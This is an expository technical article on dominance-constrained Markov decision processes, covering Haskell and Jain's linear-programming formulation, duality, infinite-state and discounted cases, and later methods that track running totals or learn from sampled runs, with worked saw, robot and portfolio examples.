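Haskell and Jain wanted risk constraints that work with occupation measures, because many do not. In 2010, Borkar and Jain had limited the CVaR of a process's total cost over a fixed number of steps. They argued that the occupation-measure approach does not apply to that problem and used an iterative algorithm instead. Dominance constraints had also been used in problems that unfold over time. *Stochastic dynamic optimization with discounted stochastic dominance constraints* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2008) requires a random sequence of rewards to dominate a benchmark sequence, and compares the two under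 a family of discount sequences. Its model has a finite horizon and linear dynamics, while Haskell and Jain allow an infinite horizon and any transition probabilities. They presented a short version, *Dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, at a control conference in December 2012 and published the full paper in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization* in 2013.

### The constraint on a typical step

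The problem has a reward r(s,a), a safety measure z(s,a) and a benchmark Y whose values all lie between two numbers, y_min and y_max. The long-run average shortfall of a policy at level η is

Z_η(π) = lim (1/T) · E[ min(z(s₀,a₀) − η, 0) + … + min(z(s_T₋₁,a_T₋₁) − η, 0) ] as T grows without bound.

The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to Z_η(π) ≥ E[min(Y − η, 0)] for every η from y_min to y_max.

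The constraint compares Y with the value of z at a step picked at random from a long run. If the machine from the earlier sections is broken 10% of the time, and z is −1 when it is broken and 0 otherwise, that value is −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 with probability 0.9. Haskell and Jain write this random value as a limit of averages, which is easy to misread, so they note that they do not mean the long-run average of z, which for the machine would be the single number −0.1. The constraint also does not concern the total of z over a run, which needs different methods.

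### Why the program stays linear

The function min(z − η, 0) has a kink, which looks like an obstacle to linear programming. But z(s,a) and η are given numbers, so the shortfall of each state-action pair is a given number too. The only unknowns are the shares x(s,a), and the average shortfall is a weighted sum of them:

Z_η = Σ min(z(s,a) − η, 0) · x(s,a).

If the benchmark has finitely many values y₁ < … < y_m, checking those levels is enough. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is then to choose numbers x(s,a) ≥ 0 that

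maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to the balance equations, Σ x(s,a) = 1, and

Σ min(z(s,a) − y_i, 0) · x(s,a) ≥ E[min(Y − y_i, 0)] for i = 1, …, m.

This is an ordinary CMDP with m limits. Its i-th cost is max(y_i − z(s,a), 0), the amount by which z(s,a) falls below y_i, and the limit on that cost is the benchmark's average shortfall below y_i. Software for ordinary CMDPs can therefore solve it without modification.

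The benchmark never falls below y₁, the lowest level, so the first limit bans every state-action pair with z below y₁. That leaves the other m − 1 limits. By the counting argument for ordinary limits, the best policy for a unichain process needs to randomise in at most m − 1 states.

The program contains no starting distribution. Haskell and Jain treat the start as part of the choice, so their optimum is the best over all policies and starting distributions. This makes no difference for a unichain process. But if a robot works in one of two buildings and can't move between them, the program may put all the shares in the building where the reward is higher, even if the robot is in the other one.

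The safety measure z must also describe what happens at each step. Reinforcement learning often replaces a random reward with its mean, which is harmless when only expected returns matter but can defeat a dominance constraint. The delivery robot's risky policy had a 10% chance of a crash scored as −10. If z is the average damage, it equals −1 for both the risky policy and the steady one, so the constraint cannot distinguish them. Designers should instead average the shortfall separately for each level, which does distinguish them.

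### Three speeds

The smallest useful example has one state, so there are no dynamics and any shares are possible. Suppose a saw operator chooses a speed at each step. Slow work earns 0 and does no damage, medium work earns 2 and does 1 unit of damage, and fast work earns 30 and does 10. The safety measure z is minus the damage, so it is 0, −1 or −10.

| Requirement | Slow | Medium | Fast | Average reward |
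|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of z at least −1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Dominate a mixed benchmark | 45% | 50% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Dominate a benchmark that is always −1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |

All three plans do the same average damage, 1 unit per step. With a limit on average damage, the operator uses the whole allowance for fast work because it earns 3 per unit of damage, while medium work earns 2.

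The mixed benchmark is 0 with probability 0.45, −1 with probability 0.5 and −10 with probability 0.05. Writing m for the share of medium work and f for the share of fast work, its three levels require the following:

- At η = −10, no step may do more than 10 units of damage, which is always true.
- At η = −1, damage beyond the first unit may average at most 0.45, so 9f ≤ 0.45.
- At η = 0, all damage may average at most 1, so m + 10f ≤ 1.

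The second requirement limits fast work to 5%. Fast work at that level uses half of the damage allowance, and the operator uses the other half on medium work. The best plan therefore matches the benchmark exactly.

The best plan sometimes differs from the benchmark, even when the operator could copy it. If medium work earned 4, the operator would do better to always work at medium speed, earning an average of 4 instead of the 3.5 from copying the benchmark. Constant medium work does the same average damage as the benchmark but never does 10 units at once, so it dominates the benchmark.

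When the benchmark is always −1, its only level is −1, and its shortfall there is zero. The constraint therefore bans fast work, and the operator always works at medium speed.

A benchmark taken from records may have thousands of different values, and a continuous one has infinitely many. A simple remedy is to group the values and replace each group with its average. Averaging removes risk, so the grouped benchmark dominates the original, and any policy that dominates the grouped one also dominates the original. This makes the approximation safe, but it can reduce the reward. In the saw example, merging −1 and −10 gives a value of about −1.8 with probability 0.55, which rules out fast work and lowers the best average from 2.5 to 2. The test points in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* are a more refined way to get a finite problem.

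### Deriving the dual

To find the dual, give each constraint a multiplier: h(s) for the balance equation of state s, g for the condition that the shares sum to 1, and μ_i ≥ 0 for the i-th shortfall limit. As in Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's work on single decisions, the shortfall multipliers combine into an increasing concave function,

u(v) = Σ_i μ_i min(v − y_i, 0).

Collecting the terms that multiply each share gives the Lagrangian

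L = g − E[u(Y)] + Σ x(s,a) · [ r(s,a) + u(z(s,a)) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s) − g ].

The multipliers now enforce the balance equations and the total, so x can be any set of nonnegative numbers. If the bracket were positive for some pair, a large enough x there would make L as large as anyone likes. The dual therefore requires every bracket to be zero or negative, in which case the best the shares can do is make the sum zero. What remains is to

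minimise g − E[u(Y)] over g, h and μ ≥ 0, subject to

g + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + u(z(s,a)) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) for every pair (s,a).

This is the dual of an ordinary CMDP with u(z(s,a)) in place of −λc(s,a), and solving it determines how steeply the penalty rises as z gets worse. The dual is also a linear program. Haskell and Jain contrast it with the earlier duals for dominance constraints, which are general convex problems over infinite-dimensional spaces.

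In every state that the best policy visits in the long run, the inequality holds with equality for the actions it uses, which gives the optimality equation

g + h(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + u(z(s,a)) + Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) }.

This is the usual equation for an average-reward MDP with u(z) added to the reward. The inequality can be strict in states that the process leaves for good, so the equation need not hold there.

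When z has only two values, the dominance constraint limits how often the worse one occurs. For the machine, a benchmark that is −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise gives the same 10% limit on downtime as before, with the same multipliers, so u is −1.5 for a broken machine and 0 for a normal one.

### What the prices mean

The saw has a single state, so h cancels, and the dual inequalities only require g to be at least r + u(z) for each speed. The best plan under the mixed benchmark uses all three speeds, so all three inequalities must hold with equality. Slow work gives g = 0. Medium work gives 2 − μ₀ = 0, so the multiplier at η = 0 is 2. Fast work gives 30 − 10 × 2 − 9μ₁ = 0, so the multiplier at η = −1 is 10/9. The multiplier at η = −10 can be zero.

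| Speed | Reward r | u(z) | r + u(z) | r + 3z, under the limit on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Fast | 30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is 2 for the first unit of damage in a step and 2 + 10/9, or about 3.11, for each further unit. Under the limit on the average, the penalty is 3 for every unit, which makes medium work unattractive. The benchmark's expected utility is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.05 × (−30) = −2.5, so the dual value is 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, the same as the best average reward.

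Complementary slackness, the rule that a constraint with room to spare has a price of zero, adds a general fact about u. Summing that rule over all the levels shows that the best policy and the benchmark have the same expected utility:

Σ u(z(s,a)) x(s,a) = E[u(Y)].

A decision-maker with the utility u found by solving the program would therefore be indifferent between the policy's damage record and the benchmark's, so the constraint only just holds for u. Under every other increasing concave utility, the policy's record is at least as good.

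The function u also shows how a change in the benchmark would affect the best average reward. Suppose the saw's benchmark allowed 10 units of damage on 6% of steps instead of 5%, with 1% fewer steps free of damage. Its expected utility would fall by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3, and the best average reward would rise by the same amount, to 2.8. If the benchmark allowed such damage on only 2.5% of steps, the best average reward would fall to 1.75. A safety board unsure about its benchmark can use these figures to compare the reward available under each version. As with any shadow price, the figures hold only while the same u remains optimal.

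As with ordinary constraints, the multipliers alone do not determine the policy, because all three speeds tie at r + u(z) = 0. Finding each speed's share requires solving the original program.

### Why the finite case needs no Slater condition

Dominance constraints usually fail the Slater condition. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Exact penalization, level function method, and modified cutting-plane method for stochastic programs*, trace this failure to the benchmark's worst value. The benchmark has no shortfall there, so the inequality becomes a cost limit of zero, which no decision can satisfy strictly. Haskell's doctoral dissertation, *Aspects of optimization with increasing concave stochastic order constraints*, perturbs the problem to avoid the same failure when there are several outcomes.

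Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's remedy is to start the range of η slightly above the benchmark's worst value. This makes the theory work but weakens the protection against extreme outcomes. If the range starts at −9 for the saw's mixed benchmark, a policy that does 59 units of damage once in a thousand steps and none otherwise satisfies every remaining inequality, although the benchmark never does more than 10. Another remedy adds a small tolerance to every inequality. Sun and colleagues avoid both remedies by rewriting the inequalities so that they describe the same decisions but can hold strictly. This works if some decision dominates the benchmark at first order and always stays above the benchmark's worst value.

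Haskell and Jain don't need any of these remedies when there are finitely many states and actions. Their unknowns are the shares, and the shortfall is linear in the shares, whereas it is not linear in the random outcome that was the unknown in the earlier work. The linear-programming proof that ordinary CMDPs have zero duality gap therefore carries over, and it requires only that a feasible policy exist.

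The dual can have a solution even when the Slater condition fails, as in the saw example with a benchmark of −1 for certain. The only inequality there bans fast work and can never hold strictly. The dual requires g ≥ 2 for medium work and g ≥ 30 − 9μ for fast work, so its minimum is g = 2, which any multiplier μ ≥ 28/9 achieves. The only effect of the failed Slater condition is that the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

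It also makes the answer fragile. If medium work actually did 1.01 units of damage, it would fall below the benchmark, so the program would ban it as well and the best average reward would drop from 2 to 0. Many of the primal-dual algorithms in earlier sections assume the Slater condition. Before using one, designers can remove the banned state-action pairs and drop the lowest level. For the mixed benchmark, slow work then satisfies both remaining limits with strict inequality.

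### Infinitely many states

When the state space is infinite, the shares become a probability measure over state-action pairs and the sums become integrals. The prices also become a measure, Λ, spread over the levels from y_min to y_max:

u(v) = ∫ min(v − η, 0) Λ(dη).

The slope of u at v is the total price on all levels above v, so u can now curve smoothly.

An optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to exist, the gap between the two programs may not be zero, and the dual may approach its infimum without reaching it. Like Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre, Haskell and Jain reserve the term "strong duality" for cases where the duality gap is zero and both programs also have optimal solutions.

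To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, Haskell and Jain assume that some policy is feasible and that small changes in the state or action change the distribution of the next state only slightly. They also assume that the reward is never positive and that, for any ε, the state-action pairs with a reward of at least −ε form a compact set. A queue whose reward is minus the number of people waiting meets the compactness condition, because only finitely many queue lengths have a reward above any given level. The condition would fail if the queue could grow without limit but the reward never fell below −1. Compactness prevents a sequence of improving policies from producing longer and longer queues without limit.

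The safety measure must be bounded and upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never lower than the limit of its values nearby. The length of an unlimited queue must therefore be capped, for example at 1,000, before it can serve as a safety measure. Under these assumptions, Haskell and Jain take a sequence of policies whose rewards approach the best value and show that a subsequence of their occupation measures converges. By upper semicontinuity, the limit attains the best reward and meets every shortfall requirement.

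The preprint's proof that the gap is zero relies on the false claim that functions that converge at each point of a closed interval also converge uniformly. One counterexample is a sequence of functions that are zero at the left end of the interval and have a spike of height 1 that gets narrower and moves towards that end. These functions converge to 0 at every point, but not uniformly, because their peaks stay at 1.

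The result still seems to hold, because pointwise convergence is enough. Suppose the occupation measures converge, and at each level η their shortfalls, minus some nonnegative slack, converge to a continuous function f(η). By upper semicontinuity, the limiting measure's shortfall is at least f(η) for every η. This shortfall and f are both continuous in η, so their difference is the continuous nonnegative slack that the proof requires.

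To ensure that the dual has an optimal solution, Haskell and Jain assume that some sequence of dual solutions approaches the lowest value while g, h and Λ all stay bounded. This is a strong assumption, and a small example violates it. Let the action a be any number from 0 to 1, with a reward of a − 1 and z = −a², and let the benchmark be 0 for certain. Only a = 0 dominates the benchmark, so the best value is −1. With a total multiplier of μ, the penalty from u for action a is at most μa², so for large μ the dual value is at least 1/(4μ) − 1. The dual value approaches −1 as μ grows but never reaches it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but there is no optimal utility function and no corresponding optimality equation.

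### Several safety measures at once

Systems often have more than one quantity to protect. Haskell and Jain mention a wireless network in which z lists the service rates of n customers. A separate dominance constraint for each customer is easy to add but does not account for whether bad outcomes happen together. Suppose the benchmark serves two customers in turn, so that at each step one receives 1 unit and the other receives nothing. A policy that serves both customers at half of the steps and neither at the other half gives each customer the same distribution as the benchmark, so it satisfies both constraints. But its total service is 0 half of the time, while the benchmark's is always 1.

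The full order for several measures compares expected utilities under every increasing concave function of all of them. With one measure, the functions min(v − η, 0) generate all the others, but with two or more, no such convenient family exists. Haskell and Jain therefore let the designer choose a family of increasing concave functions, indexed by a parameter ξ in a compact set, and require

long-run average of u(z; ξ) ≥ E[u(Y; ξ)] for every ξ.

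Each requirement is again linear in the occupation measure, and the multiplier is a weighted combination of functions from the family. For the two customers, a suitable family applies min(v − η, 0) to weighted sums of their service rates. With equal weights, this detects the policy that serves both or neither. The constraint is weaker than the full order because it covers only the chosen functions. A poor choice of functions can miss the combination of failures that matters.

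*Optimization with a class of multivariate integral stochastic order constraints* develops the same idea for general convex optimisation problems, where the multipliers are again utility functions. *Models and Formulations for Multivariate Dominance Constrained Stochastic Programs* proposes another version of the order for several outcomes. This version is directly connected to expected utility, and its second-order form needs only linear constraints.

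### Discounted rewards

The discounted problem is solved in much the same way, but the formulas in the preprint need rescaling. Haskell and Jain define the discounted occupation measure without the factor 1 − γ, so its total is 1/(1 − γ), while the benchmark's probabilities add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the constraint therefore weights the policy's shortfall 100 times as heavily as the benchmark's. For the saw with the mixed benchmark, even a policy that copies the benchmark violates the constraint. Fast work is allowed on only 0.05% of steps and medium work on 0.5%, which lowers the average reward from 2.5 to 0.025.

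Using shares that add up to 1 fixes this. The dual is then to

minimise (1 − γ) Σ ρ(s) h(s) − E[u(Y)], subject to

h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + u(z(s,a)) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) for every pair (s,a),

and the optimality equation is h(s) = max over a of the right-hand side. (The preprint also states this dual in a more abstract form, in which the inequality points the wrong way.) The starting distribution ρ matters again, as in any discounted CMDP, and the constraint now concerns a step drawn at random with discounted weights.

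### Problems too large for the exact program

The dual has an unknown h(s) for every state and an inequality for every state-action pair. To reduce the number of unknowns, Haskell and Jain suggest approximate linear programming, where h is a weighted sum of a few chosen functions of the state. They also write u as a weighted sum of a few chosen utility functions. The weights on the utility functions must be nonnegative, because otherwise u might not be increasing and concave. This condition is missing from the preprint's program.

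The approximation includes only some of the dual's solutions, so its minimum can't be below the dual's true minimum. Since every dual solution gives an upper bound on the best constrained reward, the approximation's bound is still valid, though it may be loose.

The inequalities are still too numerous, so the method checks only a random sample of them. Haskell and Jain cite a theorem of de Farias and Van Roy for the number required. With k unknowns, it is enough to draw

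(4/ε) · [ k ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ) ]

state-action pairs independently from some distribution ψ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every solution that satisfies the sampled inequalities then violates at most a share ε of all of them, as measured by ψ. With 20 functions for h, 5 for u and the unknown g, k is 26. For ε = δ = 0.01, about 76,000 samples are enough. The number does not depend on the size of the process, so it would also do for the twenty machines under a joint limit, which have 3.5 billion combined state-action pairs.

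The guarantee covers only the dual's inequalities, which determine prices and a bound on the reward. It doesn't show that a policy built from those prices dominates the benchmark, so designers would still have to test the policy against it. Dropping inequalities also loosens the dual, so its value may no longer be a true upper bound. The violated share depends on ψ, and if ψ rarely samples dangerous states, most of the violations could be there.

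Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre describe another way to reduce an infinite program to finite ones. They combine the constraints into a finite number, relax the resulting equations to inequalities, and then restrict the number of unknowns. The values of these finite programs converge to the value of the original one, but Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre note that no one has yet devised a scheme whose policies also converge.

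### The portfolio example

The paper's one application is a portfolio problem in which an investor holds n assets whose prices follow a Markov process. The state consists of the current prices and holdings, and the action is how much of each asset to buy or sell. Trades cannot add money to the portfolio or remove it, and the investor cannot hold a negative amount of an asset. The cost of trading is the sum of the squared trades. The investor minimizes the discounted trading cost while keeping the portfolio's rate of return dominant over that of a benchmark, such as a market index.

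The rate of return depends on the next prices as well as the current ones, so Haskell and Jain enlarge the state to cover two consecutive steps. With finitely many states, averaging each level's shortfall over the possible next prices would express the same constraint in a smaller program. They give no numerical results, so the example shows how to set up such a problem but not how much the constraint reduces the reward or how long the program takes to solve.

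## What if the whole return must dominate, or the model is unknown?

Haskell and Jain's 2013 constraint applies to a step picked at random from all steps of all runs, so it does not control the total damage in any one run. Suppose a robot can handle its load gently, at a cost of 0, or roughly, at a cost of 10, and each run lasts 100 steps. A persistent policy chooses once at the start of each run, handling the load roughly throughout with probability 10% and gently throughout otherwise. A spread-out policy is rough at every tenth step of every run.

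| Policy | Cost of a random step | Total cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 10 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 1,000 in 10% of runs, otherwise 0 |
| Spread-out | 10 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 100 in every run |

Both policies have the same occupation measure, so they either both satisfy a per-step constraint or both violate it, whatever the benchmark. This matters if damage accumulates, as with wear on a gearbox or a dose of radiation, but not if each rough step can injure someone on its own.

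The discounted version of Haskell and Jain's problem still constrains single steps, because its formula adds up the shortfalls of separate steps, although they introduce it with an interest in the distribution of the discounted total of z. In their portfolio example, the constraint covers the rate of return in a typical period, not the investor's final wealth.

### When per-step dominance is enough

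Per-step dominance at second order does imply something about whole runs. Let w₀, w₁, … be weights that sum to 1, such as 1/100 for each of 100 steps or (1 − γ)γ^t under discounting. The weighted average of z over a run is

A = w₀z₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The function min(x − η, 0) is concave, and Jensen's inequality states that a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values:

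min(A − η, 0) ≥ w₀ min(z₀ − η, 0) + w₁ min(z₁ − η, 0) + …

The expected value of the right-hand side is the policy's per-step shortfall, which the constraint keeps at or above the benchmark's. So E[min(A − η, 0)] is also at or above the benchmark's shortfall at every level η, and A dominates Y at second order. The discounted total, A/(1 − γ), therefore dominates Y/(1 − γ). For example, if γ = 0.99 and the benchmark always costs 1 per step, the discounted total dominates a guaranteed cost of 100.

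At η = −5, both robot policies have a per-step shortfall of −0.5. The persistent policy's run average has the same shortfall, because its cost never changes within a run and so Jensen's inequality holds with equality. The spread-out policy's run average is always −1, so its shortfall is 0. The per-step constraint therefore treats every policy as if each run repeated the cost of a single step throughout.

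The per-step constraint is therefore sufficient but sometimes too strict. When the saw operator's benchmark was always 1 unit of damage per step, the constraint ruled out fast work, and the best average reward was 2. If only the average damage over a run matters, the operator can work fast at every tenth step and slowly otherwise. Every run of 100 steps then averages exactly 1 unit of damage per step, and the average reward rises to 3.

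The argument does not carry over to first-order dominance, which must also hold for utilities that are not concave, such as one that is positive only for an undamaged load. Suppose the benchmark is −10 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. Step by step, the spread-out policy matches the benchmark exactly and so dominates it at first order. But the policy's run average is −1 in every run, so the chance of a result of −1 or worse is 100% for the run average, compared with 10% for the benchmark.

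Over very long runs, the whole-run constraint may add nothing to an ordinary limit on expected cost. In a unichain process, a policy that depends only on the current state has the same long-run average in every run. Because that average is a fixed number, it dominates Y at second order whenever it is at least Y's mean, so the dominance constraint only limits the expected average. The whole-run constraint adds protection mainly when runs are short, when early steps count more than later ones, or when the process can settle into separate sets of states.

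### Adding the running total to the state

To constrain the whole return exactly, the controller has to track the total accumulated so far. In a 2015 paper, *A convex analytic approach to risk-aware Markov decision processes*, Haskell and Jain added this running total to the state, which makes dominance constraints on the whole return linear again. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) places Haskell and Jain's paper among several that extended Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 work on CVaR, which also added the running total to the state.

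For a run of T steps, let x(s,k,t,a) be the probability that the process is in state s at step t with a running total k of z, and that the controller takes action a. These probabilities satisfy balance equations like those of an ordinary MDP, except that a step with safety value z also moves the total from k to k + z. The probability e(k) of finishing with total k is a linear function of them. For a benchmark with values y₁ < … < y_m, the constraint is then

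Σ_k min(k − y_i, 0) · e(k) ≥ E[min(Y − y_i, 0)] for i = 1, …, m.

First-order dominance and chance constraints are linear too, because they limit sums of e(k).

The delivery robot shows how much the extra information helps. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day. As before, careful driving earns 1 and does no damage, steady driving earns 2 and does 1 unit of damage, and risky driving earns 2.9 but has a 10% chance of a crash that does 10 units. The benchmark for the day's total damage is 10 on 19% of days and 0 on the rest. Dominating it at second order requires that damage never exceed 10 in a day and average at most 1.9 a day.

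The best policy drives riskily on the first trip, then riskily again if the robot has not crashed and carefully if it has. The robot crashes on 10% + 90% × 10% = 19% of days and never twice in one day, which matches the benchmark exactly. The average reward is 2.9 + 0.9 × 2.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.61. No policy can do better, because the allowance is 1.9 units of expected damage, and risky driving earns 1.9 more than careful driving per unit, while steady driving earns only 1 more.

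| Constraint | Robot knows the day's damage so far | Best daily reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage at most 1.9 | not needed | 5.61 |
| Day's total dominates the benchmark | yes | 5.61 |
| Day's total dominates the benchmark | no | 3.90 |
| Each trip dominates half the benchmark | not needed | 3.90 |

Without the running total, a robot that might crash on one trip has to drive carefully on the other. The per-trip constraint allows at most 5 units of damage on any trip, so it bans risky driving. With only a limit on average damage, the robot can drive riskily on 95% of trips and earn the same reward of 5.61, but it then crashes twice on 0.9% of days. In this example, using the running total prevents those double crashes without reducing the reward.

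### The price of remembering

The larger state makes the linear program much bigger. If each step causes between 0 and 10 whole units of damage, a run of 100 steps needs about 50,000 copies of every original state, one for each combination of step and possible total. Discounting adds even more copies, because different sequences of costs rarely add up to the same total. Even if the cost is always 0 or 1, the number of possible totals can double at every step.

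A practical program therefore rounds the totals to a grid, and the 2015 paper includes a discretisation method and finite approximations. Rounding damage up never understates it, but the errors accumulate. With a grid width of 0.01, the recorded damage can be too high by up to 1 after 100 steps. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods for such enlarged problems typically lack explicit stopping conditions or error bounds. They present approximate versions of value iteration, linear programming and policy iteration for discounted risk-sensitive problems.

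The linear form is consistent with the earlier result that chance constraints are NP-hard because the program's size grows with the number of different totals. Each extra decimal place of precision makes the program about ten times larger.

The number of extra variables depends on the number of thresholds. For one threshold g, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) starts a running total, called the stock, at −g and maximises the expected value of min(x, 0), where x is the starting stock plus the return. After each step, the method adds the new reward to the stock and divides the result by γ. The stock is the only extra variable needed because multiplying x by a positive constant multiplies min(x, 0) by the same constant, so the rescaling does not change which action is best.

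With several thresholds, the controller also needs the current discount factor, because it determines how large the remaining costs are relative to the gaps between thresholds. *Beyond CVaR* (2025), which optimises a broader family of risk measures, therefore adds both the accumulated discounted reward and the current discount factor to the state. These two variables are enough for any number of thresholds, since together they determine the stock for each one.

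### A running total in a neural network

A neural network can take the running total as an input without a grid. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, built an algorithm of this kind called utility-constrained policies (UCP). It limits the average amount by which a run's total cost C exceeds a budget b:

E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ 0.

This holds only if no run exceeds the budget, so it is the same as dominance over a benchmark that costs exactly b in every run. No policy can meet the requirement with slack, so UCP allows a small tolerance, which also lets the multiplier fall after it has risen.

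UCP's critic predicts the whole distribution of the remaining cost because the mean is not enough to compute the expected excess over the budget. Suppose a run has used 20 of a budget of 25, and the remaining cost is equally likely to be 0, 4, 8 or 12. The expected excess is (0 + 0 + 3 + 7)/4 = 2.5, but using only the mean remaining cost of 6 would give an excess of 1.

During training, the starting total is a random number between −30 and 0, so a single network learns to work with many budgets and the operator can choose one afterwards. UCP also uses an undiscounted total. A discounted total is divided by γ at every step, so with γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step run would count as about 23,000 by the end. The version with the discounted total performed much worse.

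Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested several variants on a task in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals. The budget was 25, and they trained each variant five times.

| Limit on | Running total as input | Budget varied in training | Return | Mean cost | Runs over budget | Mean cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excess (UCP) | yes | yes | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| excess | yes | no | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
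| mean | yes | yes | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| mean | yes | no | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| mean | no | – | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

Limiting the excess reduced the average overspend per run from 6.7 in the last row to 0.6 for UCP, and lowered the return by about 9%. Giving the network the running total did not help on its own. With a limit on the mean, about a third of runs went over budget with or without it.

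UCP matched or outperformed existing methods on all six velocity tasks and clearly outperformed them on all 16 navigation tasks. Judging from the table, much of this advantage seems to come from other parts of the design, such as the critic. On the car task, the best earlier return that Moghimi and Ávila Pires knew of within the usual limit was 29.08. The variant in the last row, an ordinary Lagrangian method with the same kind of critic, reached 36.7 and met the benchmark's own requirement, which is only that the mean cost stay below 25.

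The method extends to several kinds of cost, with a running total, a critic and a multiplier for each. On a harder version of the car task with three kinds of cost, tracking them separately gave a return of 14.15 and a total cost of 12.45, compared with a return of 12.5 and a cost of 17.2 when they were combined into one. A benchmark with several possible values would need a multiplier for each, but the same critic could be used for all of them. Moghimi and Ávila Pires list the lack of theoretical guarantees as the main limitation of their work.

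### Too many levels to check

A continuous benchmark gives infinitely many inequalities, one for each level, whether they apply to steps or to whole runs. A cutting-plane method starts with a few of them and adds others only as needed. It solves the linear program with the current levels, finds the level at which the solution's shortfall is furthest below the benchmark's, adds that level, and solves again.

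The saw example with the mixed benchmark takes two rounds. With only the limit at η = 0, the operator works fast on 10% of steps. The shortfall at η = −1 is then −0.9, compared with −0.45 for the benchmark, and no other level has a larger violation. Adding a limit there reduces fast work to 5% and raises medium work to 50%, which is the exact solution. In a large process, each round requires solving the whole linear program again, although the previous solution is usually a good starting point.

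The algorithm by Dai and colleagues repeatedly searches for a utility function under which the benchmark is still better. It builds this function by averaging min(x − η, 0) over the levels η at which the sampled outcomes fall short of the benchmark, then changes the decision in the direction that most increases the objective plus this utility. For first-order dominance, it uses smoothed step functions instead. With N samples per round, its memory use grows in proportion to N and its computation slightly faster, while the linear programs need memory that grows as N² and computation that grows as N³.

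If the objective and the outcome are concave in the decision, the error after T rounds is of order 1/√T + 1/√N. But the proof concerns a penalised problem whose weights on the levels sum to 1, and the solution to that problem can violate the constraint. In the saw example, the optimal multipliers are 2 and 10/9, which sum to about 3.1. With weights that sum to only 1, the operator would gain by breaking the constraint and working fast all the time. Dividing the reward by 4 first would fix this, because the optimal multipliers would then sum to less than 1.

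In a small test with eight assets and 22 years of returns, the benchmark was an equally weighted portfolio with an expected return of 10.6%. The best portfolio that dominates it at first order returns 10.65%, and the best at second order returns 11.00%. The algorithm found the second-order optimum. Under the first-order constraint, it came within 0.19% of the best return but violated the constraint at 5.4% of levels. A linear program that replaced the first-order constraint with a second-order one violated first-order dominance at 26.3% of levels.

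Larger tests used up to 100 stocks and a network of warehouses serving 100 regions. The linear and integer programs could handle at most 512 samples within an hour. In the warehouse tests, these programs had trouble finding plans that met the constraints, or found expensive ones, while the new algorithm violated the constraints at fewer than 0.1% of levels. None of these tests involved a sequence of decisions.

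### Learning from sampled runs

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the controller has to estimate shortfalls from experience. Haskell and Jain left this case to future work. But with finitely many states, actions and benchmark values, their problem is a CMDP with one limit per level, so the primal-dual methods from earlier sections apply. After each batch of data, the algorithm updates the multiplier of every level:

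μ_i ← max(0, μ_i + α · (E[min(Y − y_i, 0)] − Ẑ_i)),

where Ẑ_i is the average shortfall measured at level y_i and α is a step size. The policy then trains on the reward r + u(z), where u is the utility function that the multipliers form. If the saw's measured shortfall at −1 is −0.9 and the benchmark's is −0.45, then μ at that level rises by 0.45α. The same data serve every level, since each recorded value of z has a known shortfall at each of them.

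For whole-run dominance, the policy must also depend on the running total, and the penalty is u of the final total. As in the CVaR method of Muni and colleagues, the algorithm can spread this penalty over the run by applying u(k′) − u(k) whenever the total changes from k to k′. For the robot with multipliers of 1.9 at level 0 and 1 at level −10, the first crash of the day brings a penalty of 19 and the second a penalty of 29, so the robot has a reason to drive more carefully after a crash.

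Sampling is least informative about the worst outcomes. A dominating policy must never go below the benchmark's lowest level, and no finite number of good runs can prove that it never will. After n runs without a violation, a standard statistical bound puts the probability of a violation below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that this probability is below one in a million would take about three million such runs.

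Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, use dominance as the objective instead of a constraint. They object that a fixed benchmark cannot separate two acceptable decisions with the same expected reward, even if one dominates the other. Their algorithm compares a new decision X with the current decision X′ by

Ω(X, X′) = max over η in [a, b] of { E[max(η − X, 0)] − E[max(η − X′, 0)] }.

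If Ω is negative, X has a smaller average shortfall than X′ at every level from a to b. The algorithm searches for a decision that makes Ω sufficiently negative, adopts it as the new point of comparison, and repeats. When the search fails, no other decision improves on the current one by more than a small margin at every level.

The improvements accumulate, so apart from sampling error the final decision also dominates the first one over this range. An operator could therefore use the existing controller as a benchmark by starting from it. However, the lower end of the range, a, must be high enough for the current decision to have some shortfall there, so the comparison may omit the most extreme outcomes.

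Cen and colleagues tested this on a sequential grid-world task in which an agent walks to a goal near a cliff. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and sometimes moves in a random direction. They adjusted the task so that a short, risky route and a long, safe one had similar expected returns. Their algorithm and a standard policy-gradient method reached nearly the same expected return (0.484 and 0.479), but the standard policy fell more often. They also prove that their algorithm converges to within a margin of ε in about 1/ε² steps. The proof does not cover this task, because it assumes that each outcome is a concave function of the parameters, and here the parameters change the probabilities of outcomes.

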